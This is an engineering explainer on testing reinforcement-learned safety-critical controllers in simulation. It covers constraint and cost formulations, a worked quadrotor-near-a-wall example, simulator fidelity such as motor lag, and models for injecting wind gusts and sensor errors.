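# Testing Learned Safety-Critical Controllers in Simulation with Injected Disturbances

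## What is being tested and the terms the test uses

A controller is the part of a machine that commands its motors, valves or switches many times a second. Engineers traditionally design controllers from equations that describe the machine, but a learned controller is built from data. In reinforcement learning, the main method in this field, a program tries out commands, receives a number called the reward for each result, and adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) includes drone racing, four-legged walking and object handling among the tasks where controllers trained in simulation have worked on real machines. A controller is safety-critical if a mistake could hurt someone or wreck the machine. Its makers usually test it first in a simulator, where they deliberately add wind, sensor faults, load changes or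 worn parts and check whether the machine stays within its safety limits.

Reinforcement learning researchers use the word "policy", and control engineers the word "controller", for the same rule that turns observations into control actions.

### Why the test starts in a simulator

Testing a controller on hardware can damage the hardware. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that training a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would take months of continuous running on a physical robot, with people standing by to reset it. Testing a finished policy takes far fewer runs than training one, but a safety test is meant to find failures, and each failure on hardware may destroy the robot. Simulated crashes damage nothing, and simulations can run faster than real time. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) measured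 10 to 20 times real speed on one quad-core computer with *safe-control-gym*, a set of simulated control tasks that includes a small quadrotor. At that rate, ten thousand one-minute flights, about a week of flying, take between 8 and 17 hours.

Dangerous conditions are also rare. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* lists the rarity of safety-critical disturbances among the obstacles to learning on a real robot. Testers have the same problem because they can't schedule a severe gust of wind. A simulator can produce one on demand and replay the exact disturbance trace, meaning the full sequence of disturbance values in one run, for a second controller. Aljalbout and colleagues regard this kind of repeatability as impossible on real robots, whose behaviour always has some randomness.

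Much of this testing is needed because most learned policies come without a proof of safety. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that control theory uses a model of the machine to give guarantees for known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning adapts to new settings more easily but lacks formal guarantees. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms mainly optimise task performance and do nothing to ensure that the policy respects a safety limit during or after training.

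Some properties of learned controllers can be proved. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), some early proofs assumed linear dynamics and divided the environment into discrete cells, whose number grows very quickly with the size of the problem. More recently, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a neural controller for a quadrotor model with ten state variables in under ten minutes, together with a verified region in which neighbouring trajectories converge. But *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that large networks give loose bounds on the states a system can reach, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) still lists scalability and formal guarantees among the open challenges.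 Errors in a model also carry over to any proof about it. Mestres and colleagues derive guarantees for their training method, but acknowledge that their drone and humanoid experiments did not meet the underlying assumptions, for example about the number of sampled runs.

The evidence for most learned policies comes from tests, mostly in simulators. The weakness of simulator evidence is the reality gap, the difference between what happens in the simulator and on the real system under matching conditions. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can even score well by exploiting errors in the simulated physics.

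### The control loop and where disturbances enter

A disturbance is any influence, other than the controller's own commands, on the system, its sensors or its actuators.

1. At step $t$ the machine has a state $s_t$: its position, speed, tilt and so on.
2. The sensors turn the state into an observation $o_t$. Noise, delay or a dead sensor can corrupt it, so a disturbance can enter here.
3. The policy $\pi$ computes an action $a_t$ from the observation, for instance a thrust for each motor.
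4. The actuators carry out some version of that action, $\tilde{a}_t$. A worn propeller or a slow motor makes $\tilde{a}_t$ differ from $a_t$, which is another way in.
5. Physics takes the machine to its next state, $s_{t+1} = f_t(s_t, \tilde{a}_t, w_t)$. Wind and other outside forces arrive through $w_t$. The function $f_t$ can itself shift, as when the payload changes or the battery sags.
6. The sensors read the new state, and the loop starts again.

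*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark around the same entry points, with separate modules to perturb the observation, the action and the environment. It also allows a corrupted reward, which affects a policy only while it is learning. Yuan and colleagues also randomise the vehicle's starting state and mass properties.

The policy is tested in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes the next observation. Suppose a range sensor reads 10 cm too long. The policy steers the drone 10 cm closer to the wall than intended, the next reading shows the intended distance, and the drone stays there. A tester who fed recorded observations to the policy and graded its actions one by one would miss this, because those actions would never move the drone. The simulator also has to check safety limits against the true state, because a log of the faulty sensor's readings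 would show 0.55 m when the real distance was 0.45 m.

An episode is one run of the loop, from a starting state to a time limit or an early end such as a crash. Results vary between episodes because the disturbances vary. They also vary between training runs because training is random. The training seed is a number that fixes all the random choices in a complete training run, so the same method with a different seed yields a different policy, sometimes a much worse one. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) therefore trained each method with ten seeds as standard in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, and averaged each final policy's results over 128 test episodes.

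A process is nonstationary if its statistics or dynamics change over time, within an episode or between episodes. A regime is a period during which they stay the same. Gusts that differ from second to second can still be stationary if their average strength and rhythm hold steady, but wind that doubles in average strength after half a minute is nonstationary. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) simulate a running robot that loses its back leg or its front leg, and later gets it back, at intervals of a million time steps. The learning algorithm is told when each change happens, which is a generous assumption, since there is no such signal when a propeller cracks.

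### Constraints, costs and the constrained Markov decision process

A constraint is a limit on states or actions that defines safe operation, written as $g(s_t, a_t) \le 0$ for some function $g$. A violation is a time step that breaks the constraint, but people also use the word for a whole episode that contains such a step, so two "violation rates" may count different things. A cost is a number that accumulates when the system breaks a constraint. In the simplest version, $c(s_t, a_t) = 1$ on a violating step and 0 otherwise, so an episode's total cost is its number of violating steps.

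The standard formal model puts reward and cost side by side. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; the "Markov" part means that this probability depends on nothing earlier. A constrained Markov decision process adds the cost function $c$ and a budget $d$, the highest average total that counts as safe. The task is then to find the policy that solves

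$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over all episodes that could occur under policy $\pi$, across starting states, gusts and sensor noise. A policy can meet its budget under one wind distribution and fail to meet it under another, so the statement that a policy "meets its budget" is meaningless without specifying the disturbances included in the average and their frequencies.

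Coursey and colleagues extend the model to changing conditions by giving each condition its own transition rule, reward, cost and budget. They require the policy to meet the budget in every condition it has learned so far. A policy can meet a budget on average and still fail this requirement. For example, if a policy has a cost of zero in calm air and 200 in gusty air, and one episode in ten is gusty, its average cost is 20. That is within a single budget of 25, but the policy's cost in gusty air far exceeds a separate budget of 25 for that condition.

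Many papers also discount, multiplying the term for step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. This is convenient for training but can mislead in testing, because later violations count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts for less than one hundredth of a violation at the start, and one at step 3,000 counts for almost nothing. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with a discount but report the undiscounted cost per episode, which is the sensible choice for a safety test.

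### A quadrotor beside a wall

The following example uses invented numbers to show the consequences of an average limit. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, inspects a wall in wind. It has a mass of 1.0 kg, so it weighs about 9.8 N, and its maximum thrust is 1.5 times its weight, or 14.7 N. Its centre must stay at least 0.5 m from the wall. An episode lasts 60 seconds and has 3,000 control steps of 20 milliseconds each.

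Yuan and colleagues give the equations for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. With the two motor thrusts combined into a total $T$, and with a horizontal wind force $F$ added, they read

$$m\ddot{x} = T\sin\theta + F, \qquad m\ddot{z} = T\cos\theta - mg,$$

where $x$ is the distance from the wall, $z$ the height and $\theta$ the tilt. To hold its height the vehicle needs $T\cos\theta = mg$. At full thrust this allows a tilt of about 48 degrees and leaves a horizontal force of about 11 N. If the wind pushes steadily towards the wall with more than that, no controller of any kind can hold both height and distance.

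The safety constraint is $0.5 - x_t \le 0$ at every step, and the cost is 1 for each step that breaks it. The budget is $d = 25$, the threshold below which Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe. Their tasks and cost signals are different, so the number is only illustrative, but here it would permit an average of half a second per flight inside the forbidden strip. The example considers three invented policies.

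| Policy | What happens | Average cost per episode | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drifts slightly too close for 10 steps in every flight and never touches the wall | 10 | 100% |
| B | Flies 99 of 100 episodes cleanly; in the other, wind pins it to the wall for 2,000 steps | 20 | 1% |
| C | Flies into the wall at 2 m/s in every episode, and the simulator stops at contact | about 12.5 | 100% |

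All three policies meet the budget, but Policy C is alarming because it crashes the drone on every flight. The drone crosses the last half metre in a quarter of a second and incurs 12 or 13 steps of cost before the crash ends the episode. No cost can accumulate after that, so the policy uses only half of its allowance.

If the limit must hold at every step, all three fail. If at most 1% of episodes may contain a violation, B passes and the other two fail. Brunke and colleagues sort such requirements into three levels: hard constraints, which hold at all times; probabilistic constraints, which hold with a stated probability; and soft constraints, which the designer only encourages. The limit on expected total cost is a soft constraint, but it is the most widely adopted form in safe reinforcement learning, according to Tomilin and colleagues.

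Part of the reason is convenience. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so an algorithm can train on a weighted combination of the two. Requirements that must hold with certainty usually lower the reward. Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability of any violation during an episode, but they found that a cost defined on whole episodes tended to stall learning, so they trained on a cumulative cost instead.

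There is a bridge between the two kinds of limit, though it carries traffic in one direction. If $N$ is the number of violating steps in an episode, then

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N],$$

because every episode with a violation contributes at least 1 to the average. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a limit on the expected number of violating steps is a conservative stand-in for a limit on the chance of any violation. To guarantee a chance of at most 1% in this way, the quadrotor's budget would have to drop from 25 to 0.01, or one bad step in every 300,000. The converse fails, as policy B shows: its chance of a violation is 1%, and its average cost is 20.

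An average limit suits harms such as motor heating, which adds up over a flight, so a little more now can be offset by a little less later. A collision cannot be offset, so the limit for the wall should apply at every step, whatever the policy was trained on. The requirement also has to state the range of disturbances it covers, because if gusts can be arbitrarily strong, some gust will exceed 11 N for long enough that no controller could prevent a collision. One bad step in a test shows that the controller fails the requirement, but clean episodes, however many, only make a violation less likely.

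### The evaluator's decisions

An evaluator has to settle the following, preferably in this order and before looking at results, because someone who chooses the measure last can choose one that favours the controller they prefer.

1. What is the claim: which policy or training method, which constraint, under which conditions, and with what tolerated probability of violation?
2. Which simulator contains the physical effects that could break the constraint?
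3. Which disturbances enter the loop, at which points, and how strong are they?
4. How do they change within an episode and from one episode to the next?
5. Which numbers will measure safety, and which will measure how well the policy does its task?
6. Which other controllers face the same traces, and what information does each of them receive?
7. How many training seeds and how many test episodes are enough?
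8. How will the test look for failures too rare to turn up in ordinary episodes?
9. Which measurements on the real system will check the simulator?

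## Stating the safety claim and choosing a simulator

"The drone keeps its distance from the wall in wind" is too vague to test, because if the drone hits the wall, its makers can reply that the gust was unreasonably strong or that the battery was low. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) gives a stricter definition, under which a system is safe if it never enters a stated unsafe set when it starts within a stated set of initial states. For the drone, this means stating where it may start and where it must not go. But tests can't prove that it will never go there, so a claim meant for testing states a probability instead.

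### The five parts of the claim

A testable claim specifies the system, the operating conditions, the disturbance distribution, the time horizon, and the highest acceptable failure probability with a confidence level. For the quadrotor, the claim could read as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Part | Quadrotor claim (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| System | One frozen policy on a 1.0 kg quadrotor with 14.7 N maximum thrust, a range sensor and a 20 ms control step |
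| Operating conditions | Flat outdoor wall; start at rest, 1 to 2 m from the wall; battery above 40%; no payload |
| Disturbance distribution | Average wind force towards the wall between 0 and 3 N, all values equally likely; in half the flights it doubles at a random moment; gusts add a standard deviation of 1 N; total force capped at 8 N; constant range error between −5 and +5 cm |
| Time horizon | One flight of 60 seconds, or 3,000 steps |
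| Failure probability and confidence | At most 1% of flights contain a step with the drone's centre less than 0.5 m from the wall; 95% confidence |

The 8 N cap is below the about 11 N that the vehicle can counter. "System" covers everything that will fly with the policy, so if the real drone has a backup autopilot that takes over near the wall, the simulated drone needs it too.

The failure probability is the earlier $\Pr(N \ge 1)$, the chance of at least one violating step in a flight. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated chemical processes, uses the same measure for several constraints at once. Limiting the failure probability is different from limiting the chance of a violation at each step. Suppose the quadrotor has a 1% chance of being too close at each of its 3,000 steps. If the violating steps fill entire flights, 1% of flights contain a violation, but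 if they are spread evenly, every flight contains about 30.

The time horizon matters just as much. If each flight has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation over 100 independent flights is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An operator who flies 100 times a week should therefore expect a violation in most weeks, and may want to state the claim per week. Chemical plants need other horizons. Bloor and colleagues simulate a stirred reactor for 25 minutes and an extraction column for 60 hours, with 60 control decisions in each case.

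The test's 95% confidence level means that if the policy's true violation rate is above 1%, the test will wrongly pass it at most one time in twenty. This accounts only for chance in which flights were sampled. If the simulator leaves out an effect that pushes the drone into the wall, the claim can be false for the real drone even though the test meets its confidence level.

### When the policy keeps learning

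A thousand test flights of a frozen policy are a thousand repeats of one experiment, because the policy is the same function on every flight. If the policy updates itself in use, it is a different function by flight 500, so the safety claim has to name the learning algorithm, its settings and its starting policy, and the horizon has to cover the whole period of learning. Each repeat of the experiment is then an entire learning run, including every exploratory action.

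An average over that period can hide a high violation rate in the early flights. Suppose a learner violates the limit in 5% of its first 20 flights and in 0.1% of the next 980. Its average rate is about 0.2%, well below the allowed 1%, yet the chance of at least one violation in the first 20 flights is 64%. For such a learner, it would be better to limit the chance of any violation during the run or to state a separate limit for the early flights. Kushwaha and Biron note that most real applications, such as drones in unknown surroundings, need safety during training as well as afterwards.

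### Solving a simulator or standing in for deployment

Whether a controller will keep learning after deployment also affects how it may use the simulator. In *Position*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue that reinforcement learning researchers mix up two aims. One is to solve the simulator, for example by finding the best controller for a simulated wastewater plant to judge the plant's design. The other is to use the simulator as a proxy for a deployed system that keeps learning, where the learner has only one world to learn in and every reward counts. The two aims permit different methods and call for different measures of performance.

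| | Solving the simulator | Proxy for learning in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the environment | Any number in parallel | One |
| Jumping to a chosen state, or sampling several outcomes of one action | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Suitable methods | Any method from the other column, plus planning with the simulator itself and parallel tuning | Learning from a single stream of experience; planning with a learned model |
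| Measures | Expected return of the best policy found; total computation | Average return over the whole of learning; amount of data needed |

Their main experiment uses PQN, an algorithm that collects data from many simulator copies at once, on a simplified version of the Atari game *Asterix*. They compared 128 copies with a single one over 30 training seeds. Performance dropped with one copy when the other settings were unchanged. Collecting 4,096 steps before each update restored the original balance between data and updates and fixed the drop, but learning was then much slower than with 128 copies. Someone who chose PQN for its published speed would lose that speed on a real machine.

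Two further experiments concern how to measure performance. Vandergrift and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for 50 million steps and saved the best policy found along the way. The saved policy kept its score while the learner's performance deteriorated, which is fine for someone who wants to solve the simulator but not for someone who plans to leave the learner running. They also found that two other algorithms earned less return while learning than frozen copies that took no exploratory actions. The gap was small, as the paper acknowledges, but it would grow wherever a single exploratory action can wreck an episode, such as beside a wall.

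The experiments use games and standard benchmark tasks, and none of them counts safety violations. But the argument doesn't depend much on the experiments, because nobody can make 128 copies of a real drone's surroundings at will or undo a crash. One objection is that readers can tell from context which aim a paper has. Vandergrift and colleagues answer with the example of Dreamer, an algorithm that learned to play Minecraft. Dreamer learns its own model of the world, which it wouldn't need if the aim were only to solve Minecraft, since it could plan with the game itself. But it trained on 64 copies of the game, which a deployed learner would not have.

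The paper sets aside a third case, in which engineers train a policy in simulation and then transfer it to the real system. The quadrotor claim is an example of this case. The quadrotor's makers and the tester may both run thousands of copies and restart from any state, because only the finished policy leaves the simulator. But if the makers choose the best of 20 saved policies by their scores on the test flights, the winning score is partly luck, and the tester must check the claim on new flights.

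### What "realistic" can mean

A simulator can be accurate in one respect and crude in another, so a claim that it is realistic needs to specify which aspect is realistic. The most obvious aspect is the dynamics, meaning the equations of motion and their parameters. The two-dimensional quadrotor equations given earlier treat the vehicle as a rigid body and leave out how its rotors disturb the air near a wall.

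Actuators add their own behaviour. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, model a motor that needs time to reach the speed the controller asks for:

$$\dot{\Omega} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,(\Omega_d - \Omega),$$

where $\Omega$ is the rotor speed, $\Omega_d$ the desired speed and $\tau$ the motor's time constant. With an illustrative $\tau$ of 50 ms, a rotor makes only a third of the requested change within one 20 ms control step. A simulator without this equation delivers the full change at once.

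Realistic sensing can make a task much harder. In the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues gave four algorithms small camera images instead of exact state readings. All four earned less reward, and those designed to stay within a cost budget no longer did so reliably. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned a meaningful policy from images.

Timing covers delays in sensing, computing and communication. At 2 m/s, a 40 ms delay means that the drone is 8 cm closer to the wall than its controller's position estimate indicates. Other agents matter wherever people, vehicles or machines share the space. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes moving objects that interact with the robot. For a car, though, the tester also needs to know whether simulated drivers react to it, because drivers that follow fixed paths will never brake to avoid a collision.

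Which of these effects are necessary depends on the claim. A tester can list the physical effects that could cause the constraint to be violated and check that the simulator models each one. For a quadrotor that measures distance with a range sensor, the list includes motor lag, the thrust limit, sensor error and delay, but the test doesn't need photorealistic images of the wall.

### What happens when the motors are missing

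Kunapuli and colleagues measured the effect of leaving the actuators out of the simulation. They tested two kinds of quadrotor controller on following looping paths. One was a neural network trained with PPO. The other was a classical geometric controller, which computes thrust and tilt from a formula with adjustable gains. An automatic search tuned the gains to the same reward that trained the network. They optimised one version of each controller with rigid-body dynamics only and another with motor lag and thrust limits as well, then ran all four in 1,000 trials with the motor effects switched on. The highest possible reward was 15.

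| Controller | Optimised under | Average reward | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Simple dynamics | 2.9 | 0.86 m |
| Learned | Motor lag and limits | 13.1 | 0.16 m |
| Classical | Simple dynamics | 12.7 | 0.23 m |
| Classical | Motor lag and limits | 12.6 | 0.18 m |

The learned policy's performance collapsed with motors it had never trained on. Its typical error of 0.86 m would be disastrous beside a wall where the limit is 0.5 m. Kunapuli and colleagues think the policy had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which works only if the motors respond instantly. The classical controller has a fixed structure and far fewer adjustable parameters, so it had less opportunity to exploit the absence of motor lag.

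A test in the simple simulator would not have revealed the problem. In a separate comparison under simple dynamics, the learned quadrotor controller averaged 14.2 and the classical one 13.4, so an evaluator who relied on that comparison alone would have preferred the learned controller.

The choice of simulator also affects classical controllers. Tuning with motor effects reduced the classical controller's position error, although its average reward barely changed and varied more from trial to trial. The result shows that omitting one effect from a simulator can reverse a ranking. Effects other than motor lag may also be worth adding. The "realistic" model is still a simulation and assumes no delay in the controller, so the better policy might not keep its score on a real drone.

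### Comparing the suites

Four general suites cover much of what a tester might need, but they were built for different purposes. The speeds in the table come from Yuan and colleagues for their own suite, and from Tomilin and colleagues for CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium.

| Suite | Constraints | Disturbances | Classical baselines | Speed | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe-control-gym | Limits on states and commands, available as formulas | Noise, steps and impulses on commands and readings; outside forces; varied mass and inertia | Linear-quadratic and model predictive control | 10–20 times real time for one copy | Cart with a pole; quadrotor in one or two dimensions |
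| Safety-Gymnasium | Costs for speeding, contact or entering hazards | Moving obstacles, random goals | None in its library of 16 safe learning algorithms | Peaks at 3,000–20,000 steps per second | Simulated robots, including cars, legged robots and hands |
| CRAX | Cost budgets for hazards, speed, height, contact and boundaries | Random hazards, moving goals | None among its baselines | Peaks at 340,000 to about 1 million steps per second | Simulated robots; some collision types missing |
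| PC-Gym | Limits on process states | User-defined changes, such as in feed concentration | Model predictive control with perfect foresight | Small sets of equations, about 60 decisions per episode | Reactors, an extraction column, a crystalliser |

Model predictive control repeatedly solves for the best sequence of commands over the next few steps and applies the first command. For the quadrotor claim, safe-control-gym is the natural starting point because it can apply an outside force to the vehicle and corrupt its readings. A tester would still have to add the motor lag, a third dimension and the wind model.

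Domain-specific simulators include physics that general suites lack. Grid2Op simulates power grids, with limits on line loading and disturbances such as changing demand and line failures. It models steady power flows, so it can't test a controller that has to respond within a fraction of a second. BOPTEST supplies building models with weather and occupancy for testing heating and cooling controllers. Simglucose simulates patients with type 1 diabetes, whose meals act as disturbances to an insulin controller. For flight, Yuan and colleagues point to AirSim and Flightmare for camera-based work and to gym-pybullet-drones for several drones at once. CARLA and MetaDrive simulate driving.

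Some of these simulators are maintained more actively than others. Yuan and colleagues released version 1.0.0 of safe-control-gym in October 2024, and it was still the newest version in May 2026 according to *Recent Releases of safe-control-gym*, a page on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The newest Safety-Gymnasium release, version 1.2.0, was almost three years old in June 2026 according to the index's *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, and ecosyste.ms reproduces installation notes that rule out Python 3.11. EPyT-Control, a simulator of water networks, had several releases in 2026 and supports Python 3.14, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of EPyT-Control*. CRAX appeared in 2026 and PC-Gym in 2024, but a publication date is weak evidence that anyone still fixes bugs. For those two and the other domain simulators, a tester should check for recent code changes and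 see whether bug reports get answers.

An old simulator can still give valid results if the tester archives the exact version with everything it depends on. But those dependencies may stop being maintained. Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym partly because it connected to its physics engine through mujoco-py, a library whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021.

### Speed and fidelity

CRAX gets its speed by running thousands of copies of a simulation at once on a graphics processor. The 10,000 one-minute quadrotor flights mentioned earlier come to 30 million control steps, which would take 30 to 90 seconds at CRAX's peak rates instead of 8 to 17 hours. This compares only rates, because CRAX has no quadrotor and its figures come from a far more powerful machine. The gain also depends on running many flights at once. Tomilin and colleagues found Safety-Gymnasium faster when there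 were few copies. Their full set of experiments comparing methods takes two weeks on one processor, and they estimate it would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

Some of the speed comes from simplifying the physics. The engine behind CRAX lacks certain collision types, so it can't simulate some accidents. The length of the physics step also matters. Yuan and colleagues update the physics 1,000 times per second, and Kunapuli and colleagues 100 times. A drone moving at 2 m/s travels 2 mm between updates at the higher rate and 2 cm at the lower one. An error of 2 cm may be tolerable when checking a 0.5 m distance limit, but it is too large to simulate the collision itself well.

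More episodes can't make up for missing physics. The learned quadrotor controller trained on simple dynamics averaged 14.2 over 1,000 trials under those dynamics, with a standard error of about 0.015. It scored more than 11 points lower when the simulator included motor effects, and a million trials without those effects would only have estimated the 14.2 more precisely. Adding a missing effect can take little extra computation when the tester knows which one it is. Motor lag adds four numbers to a quadrotor's state, one per rotor, whereas detailed airflow or camera images can slow a simulator severely.

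A tester who needs both speed and detail can run most flights in a fast simulator and replay a random sample of the same disturbance traces in a slower, more detailed one. Suppose violations occur in 40 of 10,000 flights (0.4%) in the fast simulator and 15 of 500 (3%) in the detailed one. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, so the fast simulator must be missing something that matters near the wall. The claim that at most 1% of flights have a violation fails.

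## Choosing which disturbances to inject and how strong

The quadrotor claim covers gusts and a range-sensor error, but a simulator's default noise may test neither. Gu and colleagues offer Gaussian and uniform noise as the default options in Robust-Gymnasium. If a tester redraws such noise at every control step, the quadrotor's inertia averages out most of it. The tester has to decide where each disturbance enters, how long it lasts and how strong it is, and check that some controller could withstand it.

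### Five places to inject a disturbance

Safe-control-gym, by Yuan and colleagues, can inject disturbances at all five entry points in the table below. For readings and commands, it provides white noise (an independent random value at every time step), a step (a lasting offset) and an impulse (a brief spike). Robust-Gymnasium can apply a disturbance at every time step, once per episode or at intervals.

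| Entry point | Typical injection | Real fault it imitates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Noise, offset or spike added to a reading | Electrical noise; a knocked sensor; one false echo | Late or frozen readings; errors that depend on the wall's surface |
| Actions | Noise, offset or spike added to a command | Uneven motor speed; a badly calibrated motor | Motor lag; a worn propeller, which loses a share of its thrust |
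| Physical parameters | Different mass, inertia or body dimensions | A payload; differences between units | A payload that swings |
| External forces | A push on the body | Wind; a bump | Airflow that changes with the drone's speed or its distance from the wall |
| Initial state | Random position, speed or tilt | A rough take-off or handover | Anything that goes wrong later in the flight |

The form of the injected disturbance matters. For example, if propeller wear reduces the illustrative quadrotor's thrust by 10%, the tester should multiply the thrust by 0.9. The loss is then about 1 N at hover and 1.5 N at full thrust. A fixed offset of 1 N would be too small when the drone uses full thrust against the wind, and zero-mean noise on the commands would remove no lift on average.

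The effect of a given noise level also depends on the units of each reading. Gu and colleagues tested a simulated running robot with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on its observed state. On the quadrotor, the same number would mean a position error of 10 cm and a tilt error of almost 6 degrees, which would produce a sideways force of about 1 N if unnoticed. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, offers noise scaled to each reading's usual spread.

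Additive noise doesn't reproduce the effects of delay either. Chen and colleagues note that Robust-Gymnasium lacks delay, and they include it in their own tests. When commands reached a simulated one-legged hopper 8 to 16 ms late, its score fell by about two-thirds, because late commands make a balancing robot fall over.

### Why a gust has to last

Suppose the gusts at the wall have a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s. A simulator can reproduce this standard deviation with white noise sampled at 50 Hz, the quadrotor's control rate, or with gusts that build and fade over a second or two, but the two push the drone very differently.

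With white noise, one second contains $n = 50$ independent values. The variance of their average is $\sigma^2/n$, so the standard deviation of the average is

$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.21 \text{ m/s}.$$

Real air has inertia, so the wind now resembles the wind a moment ago. The simplest model of this is a first-order correlated gust, in which the correlation between the wind at times $t$ and $t'$ is $e^{-|t-t'|/\tau}$. The time constant $\tau$ says how quickly the correlation fades. To simulate the gust, the tester keeps most of the last value at each step and adds a little fresh noise:

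$$w_{k+1} = a\,w_k + \sigma\sqrt{1-a^2}\;\varepsilon_k, \qquad a = e^{-\Delta t/\tau},$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is standard Gaussian noise. With $\tau = 1.5$ s and a 20 ms step, $a$ is 0.987 and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of only 0.24 m/s. The variance of the average over a period $T$ follows from adding up the correlation over all pairs of moments in it:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T^2}\int_0^T\!\!\int_0^T e^{-|t-t'|/\tau}\,dt\,dt' = \sigma^2\,\frac{2\tau}{T}\Big[1-\frac{\tau}{T}\big(1-e^{-T/\tau}\big)\Big].$$

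For $T = 1$ s, the factor multiplying $\sigma^2$ is $3\,[1 - 1.5\,(1 - 0.513)] \approx 0.81$, so the standard deviation of the average is $1.5 \times \sqrt{0.81} \approx 1.35$ m/s, about six times the value for white noise.

The drag law turns these speeds into forces:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,A\,v^2 .$$

Here $\rho$ is the air density, 1.225 kg/m³, and $A$ is the drag area, which this example sets at 0.05 m². An average wind of 10 m/s pushes with about 3 N, and each further metre per second adds about 0.6 N. If the controller did not react, one second of correlated gusts would typically change the 1 kg drone's speed by 0.8 m/s, compared with 0.13 m/s for white noise. A tester who used white noise could therefore report that the policy copes with 1.5 m/s gusts even though the noise barely disturbed the drone.

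The same arithmetic applies to sensors. Chen and colleagues distinguish noise that the simulator redraws at every step from a bias that it holds for a whole episode. If the simulator redraws a range error with a standard deviation of 5 cm 50 times in a second, the average error over that second has a standard deviation of only 0.7 cm. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant 5 cm bias. Slower disturbances aren't always harder to handle, however. A controller can learn to compensate for a wind that changes over minutes, while a gust that changes about as fast as the controller can respond may be the worst case.

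### The Dryden turbulence model

Aviation engineers have standard recipes for turbulence, and the Dryden model is among the most common. It passes white noise through filters, so that slow fluctuations come out stronger than fast ones. *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2024), which applies the model to a small quadcopter, gives the following spectrum for the fluctuations along the wind:

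$$\Phi(\omega) = \frac{2\sigma^2 L}{\pi V}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(L\omega/V)^2}.$$

The spectrum shows how the variance $\sigma^2$ is spread over frequencies $\omega$. $V$ is the average wind speed, and $L$ is a length scale, roughly the size of the larger eddies. This is the spectrum of the first-order gust from the previous calculation with $\tau = L/V$, the time an eddy of length $L$ takes to blow past. The sideways and vertical components use slightly more complicated filters.

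The choice of $L$ makes a large difference. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) fixes it at 10 m, which gives a time constant of 1.25 s in an 8 m/s wind. The low-altitude formula in *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* gives roughly 70 m at a height of 10 m, or a time constant of about 9 s in the same wind. With the gust strength unchanged at 1.5 m/s, this increase in $L$ raises the standard deviation of the ten-second average from 0.7 m/s to about 1.3 m/s.

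An alternative, the von Kármán model, matches measured turbulence better, according to *Spatio-Temporal Wind Modeling for UAV Simulations* (2019). That paper also cites checks that found both models reasonable for small drones at low altitude. But *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* points out that both models are stationary and Gaussian and contain no coherent structures. A drone inspecting a wall may well meet such a structure, for example a vortex coming off the edge of a roof. The quadrotor paper therefore also injects single gusts that rise smoothly to a peak, with lengths of one to ten rotor diameters, along each axis of the drone separately and in combination.

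### Setting the strength from measurements

Suppose a wind sensor at the inspection site records for ten minutes at 50 Hz. The tester can calculate the average and standard deviation directly from the log, and the time constant from the correlation between readings a fixed time apart. If readings half a second apart have a correlation of 0.72, then $\tau = -0.5/\ln 0.72 \approx 1.5$ s. Because neighbouring readings are nearly the same, the log's 30,000 readings estimate the average only about as precisely as $600/(2 \times 1.5) = 200$ independent readings would. Ten minutes of data can therefore describe that day's wind fairly well but give very little information about a gust that comes once a month. For that, the tester needs logs from many days or records from a nearby weather station. Such records often contain averages, which hide the peaks. One-second averages of these gusts would have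 a standard deviation of 1.35 m/s instead of 1.5.

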